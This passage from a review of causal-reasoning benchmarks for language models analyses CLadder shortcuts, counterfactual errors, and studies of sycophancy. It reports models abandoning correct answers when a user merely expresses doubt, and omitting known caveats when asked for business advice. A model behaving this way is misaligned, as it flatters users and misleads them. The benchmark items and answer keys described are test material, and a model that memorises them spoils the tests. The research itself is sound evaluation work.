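The researchers conclude that scale reduces rung collapse without eliminating it. But every correct answer in this subset is "no", so the collapse rate is just the error rate, and a program that always printed "no" would score perfectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, but if Chang's labels are correct, it also rejected 20 of 50 valid claims, so some of its success may come from a tendency to answer "no". GPT-5.2's collapse rate of 3.7 percent is more impressive because it accepted 45 of the 50 valid claims. Those claims were about association, though, so a fair test of rung collapse would mix sound claims about interventions in with the traps.

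We also can't tell from the rate why a model said yes. All six models accepted the claim that printing money to cover government deficits caused the Weimar Republic's hyperinflation. The answer key marks this wrong because the story doesn't compare what happened with what would have happened under another policy. The models may have relied on what they already knew about economic history instead of inferring causation from the order of events in the story. The key is also harsh, since the claim doesn't say that printing money was the only cause. Haiku lost a point for applying a similarly strict standard when it insisted that a struck match be the sole cause of the flame. Of the 42 cases that at least four of the six models got wrong, 33 came from history, so disputes like this could affect the results.

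Another case that all six models failed is more convincing. A character suspects that the results of a training programme reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The models agreed that this reasoning settled whether the programme worked. The reasoning is a good ground for doubt, but establishing whether the programme worked would require a comparison with people who did not have the training.

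The decline from 17.3 to 3.7 percent probably reflects real progress in avoiding tempting claims. The differences at the bottom of the table are smaller than the rate of disagreement about the answer key, so they are weak evidence of which model reasons best.

### Naming a flaw without acting on it

The chocolate example belongs to a test on 1,000 intervention cases with labelled traps. The detection rate is the share of cases in which the model identifies the flaw. The dissonance rate is the share of all cases in which it identifies the flaw but fails to bring its final answer into line. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of cases in which the model both noticed the flaw and acted on it. In percent:

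| Model | Detected | Detected but uncorrected | Detected and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2 | 49.5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 47.9 | 35.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.2 | 55.2 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3 | 51.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.4 | 51.1 | 26.3 |

The five models, all from 2025 or earlier, were better at noticing flaws than at acting on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to act on 63 percent of the flaws it noticed (55.2 / 87.2), and Llama, the best of the five, failed to act on 54 percent.

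In the rung-collapse results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 1.5 percent of bad claims about interventions. The cases in the two subsets differ, but probably not enough to explain a jump from 1.5 to 55 percent. It is therefore doubtful that the table shows models endorsing about half of all bad claims after explaining what is wrong with them.

A more likely explanation is that the dissonance rate counts vague or incomplete answers as well as endorsements. To count as a good refusal on the benchmark, an answer must name the trap, identify the missing information and decline to endorse the claim. In one story, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience. The missing information is whether anyone assigned different balls at random to equally skilled players. An answer that mentioned experience and then hedged would fall short of this standard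 without endorsing the claim. GPT-4o's answer about chocolate is similarly ambiguous, because a "positive relationship" could mean a correlation, which does exist, or an effect.

The test shows that these models often identified a flaw in a claim without giving a clear verdict on it. It is less certain how often they would have told a user that a bad claim was true. A user who reads only the last line of an answer could be misled in either case.

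### Three ways to get a counterfactual wrong

The benchmark allows a counterfactual claim to be judged valid, invalid or conditional, where conditional means that the story doesn't settle whether the claim is true. One example is the claim that Portland would have won six basketball championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, as Chicago did. The right answer is conditional, because the team, the coaching and the injuries would all have been different.

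Geng and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of error. Over-hedging means answering "conditional" too often, even when the story settles the question. Fatalism means dismissing a counterfactual as unknowable by nature. Hallucination means inventing a mechanism that the story doesn't support. On 200 cases, the rates in percent were:

| Model | Correct | Hallucination | Over-hedging | Fatalism |
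|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5 | 3.5 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.5 | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5 or 3.5) | 56.0 | 8.0 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 27.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 8 | 12 |

Chang classes the remaining errors as too black and white. GPT-3.5 and Haiku mostly went wrong by making things up, while GPT-5.2 more often refused to commit to an answer. Telling the models to be careful might therefore help Haiku but make GPT-5.2 worse.

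It is unclear how much GPT-5.2 over-hedges, because the two papers differ on when hedging is right. In one case, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps, and the question is whether it would have beeped if he hadn't. GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", since a timer or another trigger might have set off the machine. Geng and colleagues mark the counterfactual claim as valid and treat the answer as over-hedging. Chang describes the same story as deliberately underdetermined, and his answer key lists "conditional" for a nearly identical story in which Alice presses a button and a light turns on.

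Both papers also report that GPT-5.2 answered "conditional" 92 percent of the time, which doesn't fit the table. If only 59.5 percent of its answers were right, at least 32.5 percent must have been wrongly "conditional," but over-hedging and fatalism together account for only 25 percent. The 92 percent may come from a prompt that explicitly invited the model to abstain, in which case it measures something different.

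### A user who objects without giving a reason

The most dramatic results come from a test on 304 intervention cases. A model first said in one word whether the causal reasoning in a story was valid or flawed. Whatever it answered, the user then replied, "I suspect your answer may not be accurate. Please rethink the scenario carefully", and asked again.

The bad flip rate is the share of right answers that the model abandoned after this objection, and the good flip rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrected. Together they determine its final accuracy:

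final accuracy = first accuracy × (1 − bad flip rate) + (1 − first accuracy) × good flip rate

For Claude Sonnet: 0.967 × (1 − 0.752) + 0.033 × 1 = 0.273

| Model | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Bad flips | Good flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0 | 61.5 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5 or 3.5) | 96.7 | 27.3 | 75.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 | 84.5 | 12.7 | 64.9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6 | 20.7 | 75.8 | 5.4 |
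| GPT-3.5 | 61.8 | 87.2 | 20.7 | 100.0 |

Claude Sonnet began with 294 right answers and 10 wrong ones. After the objection, it abandoned 221 of the right answers and corrected all 10 wrong ones, which left it with 83 right. Its perfect good flip rate is therefore based on ten cases. GPT-5.2 began with 267 right answers, lost 34 and gained 24.

Because there were only two possible answers, a model that always changed its answer would finish with 100 percent minus its first accuracy, so a more accurate model would lose more. Claude Sonnet came fairly close to this, changing its answer in 231 of the 304 cases, and it seems to have hardly reconsidered the stories. A user's doubt can be a good reason to check an answer, but a model that is right 97 percent of the time needs a better reason to change it.

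GPT-3.5 improved from 61.8 to 87.2 percent when challenged, but it may not have reconsidered the cases. Chang describes the bad flips as reversals of "flawed" verdicts, which suggests that "flawed" was usually the right answer in this subset. If so, GPT-3.5 may simply have drifted towards "flawed" when challenged, and Haiku towards "valid", without either model reassessing the arguments. A subset with equal numbers of valid and flawed arguments would show whether a model had reconsidered or had shifted towards one verdict regardless of the case.

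The one-word format probably worsened the results, since the models had no written reasoning to return to when the user objected. The test is harsher than ordinary use, where models usually explain their answers.

### Doubt and disagreement are different kinds of pressure

Geng and colleagues treat these reversals as sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. But when Chang had the user say that the conclusion seemed obvious and that colleagues agreed, it had little effect on most of the models. They did change their answers when the user asked them to think again without giving an argument.

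The two kinds of pressure also seem to work differently inside a model. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback such as "Are you sure?" worked through a different set of attention heads than a stated opinion did. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Training a model to resist opinions might therefore leave it just as vulnerable to pushback.

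In *RAudit* (2026), polite critiques led to 2.75 times as much sycophancy as strong ones, while both helped models recover from errors at similar rates. This seems surprising if sycophancy is a response to social pressure, but the content of the strong critiques may have helped as much as their tone. In one example of a strong critique, GPT-4o was told that it was offering evidence of association for a question about intervention, and was asked for the causal graph, which gave it something specific to check.

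The best recent evidence on whether newer models keep to right answers under pressure comes from facts and logic puzzles rather than causal questions. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, by insisting on a particular wrong answer for three turns. With reasoning switched off, the models almost never gave up well-known facts. On hard logic puzzles, they gave in mostly when they could not reliably solve the puzzle. They adopted the user's answer in 35.5 percent of conversations about those puzzles, compared with 3.5 percent of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve.

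The researchers reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer to any of the puzzles or equations. This is encouraging for causal questions whose answer follows from the text, because a model can work the answer out again when a user objects. It is less so for questions where the evidence leaves room for judgement. The test also involved users who pushed a specific answer, whereas the models in Chang's test gave way when users only expressed doubt.

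On probability exercises, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between a model's ordinary accuracy and its resistance to misleading suggestions. The most damaging suggestions were wrong solutions written by another model, which cut performance by 34 percent on average. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers until they saw these solutions.

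### How a request for help suppresses caution

A user can also discourage caution without objecting to anything. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, wrote six scenarios about firms that had adopted AI. In one, firms with AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted to cut meetings. None of the scenarios gave enough evidence to show that AI caused the improvement.

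Okumura presented each scenario in two ways, asking the model either to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships" (the academic version) or to give management advice that the user could present at a meeting (the practical version). Four models answered each version ten times, for 480 responses in all. A response counted as cautious only if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder or reverse causation, rather than vaguely mentioning the need for care.

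In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical requests and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The percentage of cautious responses was:

| Model | Academic request | Practical request | Practical request, after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
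| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Almost all the cautious responses in the practical condition of the first experiment came from one scenario, where the user asked "How should we judge this?" about adopting AI. In the other five scenarios, the user asked for a proposal or a way to explain the benefits, and only 1 of the 200 responses was cautious. The wording of the request is a promising explanation, but it needs its own test because Okumura noticed the difference in wording after seeing the results, and only one scenario asked an open question.

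These 2026 models were clearly able to list the problems with the evidence, but they left them out when asked for a plan. Okumura attributes this to a conflict between helpfulness and honesty. That is plausible, but the academic request also told the models to think about causal relationships, and the practical one did not. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a practical setting from the effect of being asked about causation. A neutral question, such as what the firm should conclude from the data, would have helped to distinguish the two.

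The study used only six scenarios, all in Japanese and from a single field. Repeating each one ten times doesn't show whether the results would hold for other scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of the scores, all for Opus's practical answers, and agreed with 90 percent of them. These problems are unlikely to account for a drop of more than 80 points in every model, but they make the exact percentages unreliable.

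The follow-up sentence's success is hard to interpret because caution was the right response in all six scenarios. A model that became cautious whenever somebody asked it to reconsider would score perfectly. In Chang's test, older models abandoned many right answers when asked to think again. Okumura's request was more specific and pointed the models to the right issue, which may be why it worked. Adding scenarios with sound evidence, such as a randomised trial of an AI tool, would test whether the same sentence makes models doubt that evidence too.

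For now, it is an easy precaution for anyone who uses a model to draft a proposal. But the user has to suspect a problem first, and the people most likely to be misled by a confidently worded plan are those who wouldn't think to ask.

### Summaries that strengthen causal claims

The same thing can happen when a model summarises research. In October 2026, the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* described a study of almost 200,000 cross-sectional social science articles. Cross-sectional research compares people or groups at a single point in time, which is usually weak evidence of causation. The researchers found causal language in 46 percent of the articles. The share rose from 20 percent in 2000 to 60 percent in 2024, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, a page about the same project.

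Language models often made findings sound even more causal when users asked them to simplify a study or explain its practical implications. The second request resembles Okumura's practical condition. The University of Pennsylvania team adds that summaries can shift with the user's attitudes and beliefs, so two people may get different ideas of what the same article found. In the team's experiments, people were more likely to believe that a finding was causal when the abstract used causal language, though clearly labeling the study design weakened this effect.

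When a model's summary overstates a result, the model may only be repeating an overstatement in the abstract. But the researchers also used language models to find the causal language, and certain prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts contained.

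## What does a high score on a causal reasoning benchmark show?

The CLadder benchmark (Jin et al., 2023) is a program that writes causal questions and computes the answers. Researchers can generate new questions, so a model can't do well just by memorising the test. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn et al., 2026) reports that over 380 papers have cited CLadder and more than 20 other evaluations have used its data.

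GPT-3.5 Turbo scores close to chance on CLadder, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores almost 95 percent when it reasons before answering. Clarke and colleagues argue that this rise is no evidence of formal causal reasoning, because a model can reach such scores by picking up patterns in how CLadder's program writes questions. Some of their evidence is strong, but some has a simpler explanation.

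### How CLadder writes a question

The program starts with a short story and its causal graph. Every variable has two values, such as recovered or not recovered. The program sets a probability for each variable given its direct causes, which turns the graph into a structural causal model. It then picks one of ten types of question. What *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes as a "causal engine" computes the answer from the graph and the probabilities, and templates turn the result into English. Every answer is yes or no.

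The patient example would fit this format. In the text, age would affect both treatment and recovery, and treatment would affect recovery. The text would list seven probabilities: the share of patients who are old, the treatment rate in each age group, and the recovery rates for the four combinations of age and treatment. The question would be whether giving the treatment increases the chance of recovery. The engine would compute 0.55 − 0.65 = −0.10 and record the answer "no".

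CLadder's questions supply the causal graph as well as the numbers, so, as Okumura points out, the benchmark measures formal reasoning in a closed setting. A high score can't show that a model would think of age on its own, as the hardest questions in CausalPitfalls required.

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and gave them to models from different years. These are some of the scores, in percent:

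| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | – |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0 | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 70.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 93.5 |

Small differences at the top mean little, because the answer key has faults. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, checked 50 CLadder questions by hand and found problems with eight. Two lacked necessary information, five were ambiguous and one had the wrong answer. In that last question, "zuph" has a probability of 52 percent, and "uvzi" occurs in 58 percent of cases with zuph and 23 percent of cases without it. The overall probability of uvzi is:

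0.52 × 0.58 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.41

Uvzi is therefore less likely than not, but the answer key lists it as more likely. A model that did the calculation correctly would be marked wrong. With a sample of 50 questions, the true share of faulty questions could be from about 8 to 29 percent.

### Parrots or students?

Before models did well on CLadder, *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argued that language models cannot be causal and explained why they sometimes appear to be. People learn from experiments that smoking causes cancer and write it down, and the sentence becomes part of a model's training data. The paper describes this with a meta SCM, a structural causal model whose variables encode causal facts about other structural causal models. It conjectures that whenever a language model succeeds at causal inference, its training text contained correlations between such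 facts. On this view, the language model recites causal knowledge after learning which statements go together, so it can answer a question about an intervention using only association, the lowest rung of the ladder.

This argument is powerful because it explains failures as well as successes. A model that only repeats its training text would do well on topics that people have written about and badly on others, and a user who doesn't know what was in that text couldn't tell which topics were which. No number of correct answers could refute the argument if those answers were already written down somewhere.

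Defenders of the models can reply that text contains methods as well as facts. A student who learns backdoor adjustment from a textbook and applies it to new numbers is doing causal inference, even though someone else discovered the method. CLadder's numbers are new, and in some versions its words are meaningless, so a model can't recite the answers from text. Pearl's barrier doesn't apply either, because a CLadder question supplies the graph as well as the data. On this view, a model that answers 94.7 percent of such questions correctly would have learned the method.

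Using new questions addresses the concern about recitation. But the same program generates them all, so a model could learn patterns in the program's output instead of the facts or the method.

### What a simple classifier can do

To test how far such habits would go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. Its inputs were surface features of the text, such as the number of characters; the first, second and last probabilities; which of them was larger; and whether the text contained strings like "increase", "not" or "instead of". It had no access to the causal graph, but it correctly answered 87 percent of the questions held out from training, more than GPT-5.5 did without reasoning.

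Clarke and colleagues then read the program's code and found three kinds of regularity that make answers predictable:

- **The story can give away the answer.** Settings for each story fix the direction in which each cause pushes its effect. CLadder's "easy" questions keep these directions consistent across 37 stories, and its "hard" questions reverse them. A model that recognised the story, and knew which set it came from, could often answer without using the numbers.
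- **The graph can give away the answer.** In some stories, X and Y are both causes of a third variable and nothing leads from X to Y. Changing X then never changes Y, whatever the probabilities are.
- **One word can give away the answer.** In questions about collider bias, the key is always "no" if the question is whether X affects Y, and always "yes" if the question is whether X does not affect Y. The program displays a correlation but doesn't use it to set the answer.

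Only the first of these is clearly a leak. A model that checked the graph and saw that no path of arrows leads from X to Y would be reasoning correctly, since the theory requires that check. But the questions in the other two cases are so repetitive that a right answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned or repeated a learned pattern.

The numbers also follow a pattern. Many questions about the effect of a treatment give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment would increase the chance of the outcome. A model can nearly always get these right by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This works even for some questions that list seven probabilities.

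### When is comparing two numbers the right method?

In the patient example, this rule would give the wrong answer if the question gave the overall recovery rates, 0.50 without the treatment and 0.70 with it. It would favor the treatment, even though the treatment leads to ten fewer recoveries per hundred patients. If the question began with the rates for young patients, 0.90 without the treatment and 0.80 with it, the rule would give the right answer, but only because the treatment happens to harm old patients too.

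When nothing confounds the treatment and the outcome, though, comparing the two probabilities is the correct method. The test is whether deleting every arrow that leaves the treatment d-separates it from the outcome. If it does, then P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X). In the patient example, the path treatment ← age → recovery remains open after the deletion, so the comparison is invalid. In the version where the rows record blood pressure after treatment, no path remains, so the comparison is valid.

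Such cases are common. Dai and colleagues wrote their own question generator and found that 57.9 percent of its questions about interventions and counterfactuals could be solved by a calculation from a lower rung before they corrected for this. For questions about a treatment's average effect, the figure was 73.5 percent. None of these questions would reveal rung collapse. The figures don't apply to CLadder, but they show how easily a test of intervention can turn into a test of association.

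Models can also find this rule without having been trained on CLadder. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that Clarke and colleagues chose because its training data probably did not include the benchmark, scored 52 percent overall but 88 percent on questions about average treatment effects. Most people would first try comparing the two numbers given in the question. A high score on this type of question is therefore weak evidence of causal reasoning and equally weak evidence of contamination (test material in the training data).

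A better test would pair questions that have the same numbers but different graphs, as with age and blood pressure. The two right answers would be opposite, so a model that ignored the graph would always get one wrong.

### Removing information that the question needs

Next, Clarke and colleagues deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They then deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50 percent, because the answer can't be calculated without the missing numbers, but the models stayed 11 to 21 points above that.

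The first result shows that models can do well on CLadder without being told the graph, so a high score doesn't mean that they use it. They may still be able to infer part of the graph from the rest of the question. For instance, a question that lists recovery rates by treatment and age makes it fairly obvious that age matters.

The second result is less telling, because being unable to calculate an answer is different from having no idea what it is. Suppose a question gives a recovery rate of 0.9 with the treatment, and the rate without it is missing. If a model has to say yes or no, "yes" is the sensible guess, because most possible values for the missing rate are below 0.9. If both rates are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the success of this strategy is:

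chance of guessing right when the known rate is p = the larger of p and 1 − p

average over all values of p = 0.75

A perfectly rational guesser who sees only one of the two numbers would thus score 75 percent, 25 points above chance. This figure is only an illustration, because CLadder's probabilities may follow another distribution and its other types of question work differently. But it shows that scores of 61 to 71 percent don't rule out reasoning.

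When all the probabilities are removed, a model can't guess from a single number, but it still has the graph and the story. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the graph alone is enough to answer some of the questions, and that the story can hint at the answers to others. Ideally the models would have said that information was missing, but they got no credit for that under the yes-or-no format.

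The deletions do provide a more realistic baseline than the 50 percent expected from chance on a yes-or-no test. On CLadder, a guesser with incomplete information can get nearly 70 percent, and a random forest can get 87 percent. Clarke and colleagues recommend always comparing language models with a simple model trained on the public data, which seems right.

### What shortcuts do not explain

Clarke and colleagues consider it most likely that the strongest models were trained on CLadder data and learned its patterns. Copies of the data are widespread online, and the researchers cite a report that o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. They also note that scores rose steadily with release date, but release date is a confounder because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the data and are also better at many other tasks.

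The scores for each type of question are a better test. If a model succeeds by using the same patterns as the random forest, the two should do well on the same types. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Effect on those treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Overall probability | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
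| Explaining away | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Direct effect | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
| Effect through a mediator | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Choice of adjustment (74 questions) | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Counterfactual without chance | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

("Explaining away" is the inference from one cause of a collider to another, as with the rain and the sprinkler.)

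The last row is hard to explain by shortcuts alone. On counterfactual questions in which every effect follows from its causes with certainty, the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning was right 94 percent of the time. A model that reasons at length should be able to solve these questions with simple logic, though there might be a subtler pattern that the forest's features missed.

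The collider bias results are even harder to explain by exposure to the data. These questions have the easiest shortcut in the benchmark, because one word decides the answer, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should get nearly all of them right. GPT-5.2 scored 51 percent without reasoning and 59 percent with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 70 percent with reasoning.

Scores so close to 50 suggest that some models answered "no" to both versions of the question. That is defensible if the question is whether a correlation *means* that X does not affect Y, since a correlation among selected cases doesn't establish whether X affects Y. Either way, these models had not learned the benchmark's answer key.

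Two further results count against the view that the model relies only on shortcuts. Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 81.4 to 94.7 percent. The training data were the same with and without reasoning, so exposure to them can't by itself explain the improvement. The gain was also small on questions about average treatment effects, which usually require only comparing two numbers, and much larger on questions about counterfactuals and effects through a mediator. The model could have used the extra time to apply shortcuts more carefully, but the simpler explanation is that it did the calculation.

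GPT-5.5 with reasoning also scored between 94 and 95 percent on each of CLadder's original sets of questions, including the one that contradicts common sense, so it is unlikely to have been reciting familiar facts. It also wasn't relying on a memory of which way each story usually goes, because the "hard" questions reverse the directions of the "easy" ones and it did equally well on both. But comparing the first two numbers would still work on all of these sets, because that rule ignores the nouns. Tests with nonsense words and strange causes are therefore good at detecting recitation but poor at detecting shortcuts of this kind.

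When models answer without reasoning first, they probably rely heavily on comparing numbers and similar heuristics. With reasoning, the strongest models seem to carry out many of the calculations CLadder requires. It is unclear how often they check the graph before choosing a calculation, because skipping this check rarely lowers their CLadder score.

### One missing word

Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes as units. They ran each question 100 times as written and 100 times with each token missing. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time as written, but got it wrong nearly every time when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working", which didn't change the numbers. On an almost identical question with other variable names, the model was right 8 percent of the time as written, and deleting any one of several unimportant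 tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100 percent.

No user could have guessed which version the model would get wrong, even though it gave nearly the same answer on every run.

The finding probably doesn't apply to GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Clarke and colleagues don't say whether this experiment used reasoning, but in their tables "GPT-5.2" alone means the model without it. The deletions were in questions about overall probability, where GPT-5.2 scored 75 percent without reasoning and 99 percent with it. At 99 percent, there can be few questions of this type that the model usually gets wrong, although it might still be sensitive to a missing word.

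The type of question also suggests an explanation other than pattern matching. An overall probability is a weighted average, like the sum for uvzi above. A model that must answer at once has to estimate whether that average is above or below one half, and if its estimate is close to one half, a trivial change could change its answer. The mistake would then be in arithmetic, not causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues could test this by checking whether the fragile questions are the ones with answers near 50 percent.

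### Why did frontier models fail CounterBench?

The last experiment looks the most damaging. CounterBench is a set of counterfactual questions that Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) built from formal rules and nonsense names. Clarke and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on it, and all of them scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3 percent with reasoning switched on, while the random forest scored 79.1 percent. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models' performance on CLadder doesn't generalise.

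One question, which Dai and colleagues reproduce, shows why this conclusion is doubtful. Blaf causes Ziklo, and either of them causes Trune. Trune causes Vork, which causes Lumbo. The probability of Blaf is 0.2, and we observe Trune. Would Lumbo occur if Ziklo did not?

The answer in the key is "yes", and the three steps for counterfactuals show how to reach it:

1. Trune occurred, so Ziklo or Blaf must have occurred. Ziklo occurs exactly when Blaf does, so Blaf occurred.
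2. Override the rule for Ziklo and set it to "did not occur".
3. Blaf still brings about Trune, Trune brings about Vork, and Vork brings about Lumbo.

This works only if "causes" means that the effect always follows the cause and never occurs without it. In ordinary English, "causes" requires neither. Smoking causes cancer, but many smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do. Dai and colleagues also point out that the question isn't clearly about the particular case in which Trune occurred. Someone who thought it was about preventing Ziklo in general would answer "no", because Blaf is rare and so Lumbo probably wouldn't occur.

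Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that such conventions matter a great deal. With plain prompts, most of the models they tested also scored close to 50 percent. With step-by-step prompts that spelled out the conventions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached about 90 percent. Those prompts also supplied a procedure, so we can't tell whether the procedure or the conventions helped more.

Clarke and colleagues used what they call a "one-word prompt". Dai and colleagues used different prompts and got much higher scores from some of the same models. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 50 percent in Clarke and colleagues' test and 68 percent in Dai and colleagues'. Even Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than GPT-5.5, scored 68 percent.

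The low scores are also suspiciously uniform. The thirteen runs without extra training used models ranging from one with three billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, yet all scored within four points of each other. Models that differ so much in ability would normally get different scores on a hard test. It is more likely that the same problem, such as the wording or the answer format, lowered all their scores.

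It's unclear why the random forest scored 79.1 percent on CounterBench when it did no better than guessing on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, the questions most like CounterBench. But a random forest can't reason, so CounterBench must have surface patterns of its own, and it can't settle whether the skills that models show on CLadder transfer to other tests. To find out, researchers would have to state the conventions in the prompt and let the models reason before they answer.

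Dai and colleagues have better evidence that transfer is limited, at least in a small model. They wrote questions about similar causal structures in symbols, code and stories, and most required a number instead of a yes or no. Qwen3-8B, answering without its reasoning mode, scored 75 percent on CLadder but only 25 percent on these questions. Much of that drop is unsurprising, because a number is harder to guess and some of the graphs have as many as ten variables.

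The comparison between formats is more informative. Qwen3-8B answered 35 percent of questions correctly when they were written in symbols, 20 percent when they were written as stories and 16 percent when they were written as code. The symbolic set includes five types of yes-or-no question that the other formats lack, and without them its score falls to about 28 percent. The model therefore still lost between a quarter and a half of its accuracy when the same structure was presented as a story or as code. GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, got 46 percent on a sample of 100 questions of each type.

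### Questions from the news

A model may have learned the patterns in a generator's questions even when the numbers are new. Another approach is to write questions about events that happened after the model's training ended. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024 this way, from articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between January and April 2024. They tested four models whose training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023, so the results are now out of date.

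GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with some background from the article. It wrote the easy set by imitating examples from an older benchmark. For the hard set, it summarised an article, extracted true pairs of cause and effect, and invented false ones for the wrong options. Chi and colleagues compared scores on these questions with scores on three earlier benchmarks. COPA draws on text from before 2011, e-CARE draws on text from before 2020, and ChatGPT generated the text for CausalNet.

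| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | News, easy | News, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7 | 77.8 | 85.7 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 56.5 |

Claude 3 Opus scored 30 points lower on the hard news questions than on COPA. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how recent the material was. They infer that these models could retrieve causal knowledge but not deduce anything new. Zečević and colleagues hold a similar view.

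But the questions differ in more than age. The easy and hard news sets come from the same articles, so age can't explain why Claude scored almost seven points lower on the hard one. The way the researchers constructed the questions clearly matters too. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers for both sets, and any mistakes it made would have lowered every model's score. And if the models could only retrieve what they had read, Claude's 69 percent on events it had never read about would be surprising, unless the background passages or general knowledge revealed the answers.

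Chi and colleagues' statistical check of freshness doesn't help, because they seem to have interpreted it backwards. It measures how improbable the least expected words in each benchmark were under the two Llama models. Text from a model's training data should score lower. The news questions scored lower than COPA and e-CARE, which the researchers interpret as a sign of freshness, though it would normally suggest the opposite. The most likely explanation for the lower scores is that the news questions are longer, which gives a model more context for predicting each word. The publication dates are much better evidence that the articles were new to the models.

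A fairer comparison would apply the same procedure to articles from before and after a model's training cut-off. If accuracy dropped sharply at the cut-off, memory would be the natural explanation, since the style, difficulty and errors in the answer key would be about the same for both sets.

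## Can anyone predict which causal questions a model will get wrong?

Suppose two models both score 95 percent on a test of 1,000 causal questions, 50 of which involve a mediator. Model A makes its 50 mistakes at random, while Model B gets every question with a mediator wrong and all the others right. Anyone who knew about Model B's weakness could predict which questions it would get wrong, but nobody could do that for Model A.

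How often Model B fails also depends on what its user asks. It answers every question correctly for a user who never asks about mediators, but only 60 percent correctly for a researcher who asks about them in 40 percent of questions.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, makes the same point with a formula from software engineering. If a program always treats the same request in the same way, a user's chance of a failure is:

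P(failure) = Σ P(request) × (1 if the program fails on that request, 0 if it does not)

A benchmark uses its designers' mix of questions, not the user's, so its score may not match how often the user sees failures. The number of known faults is no better a guide. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

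### Forecasts for single questions

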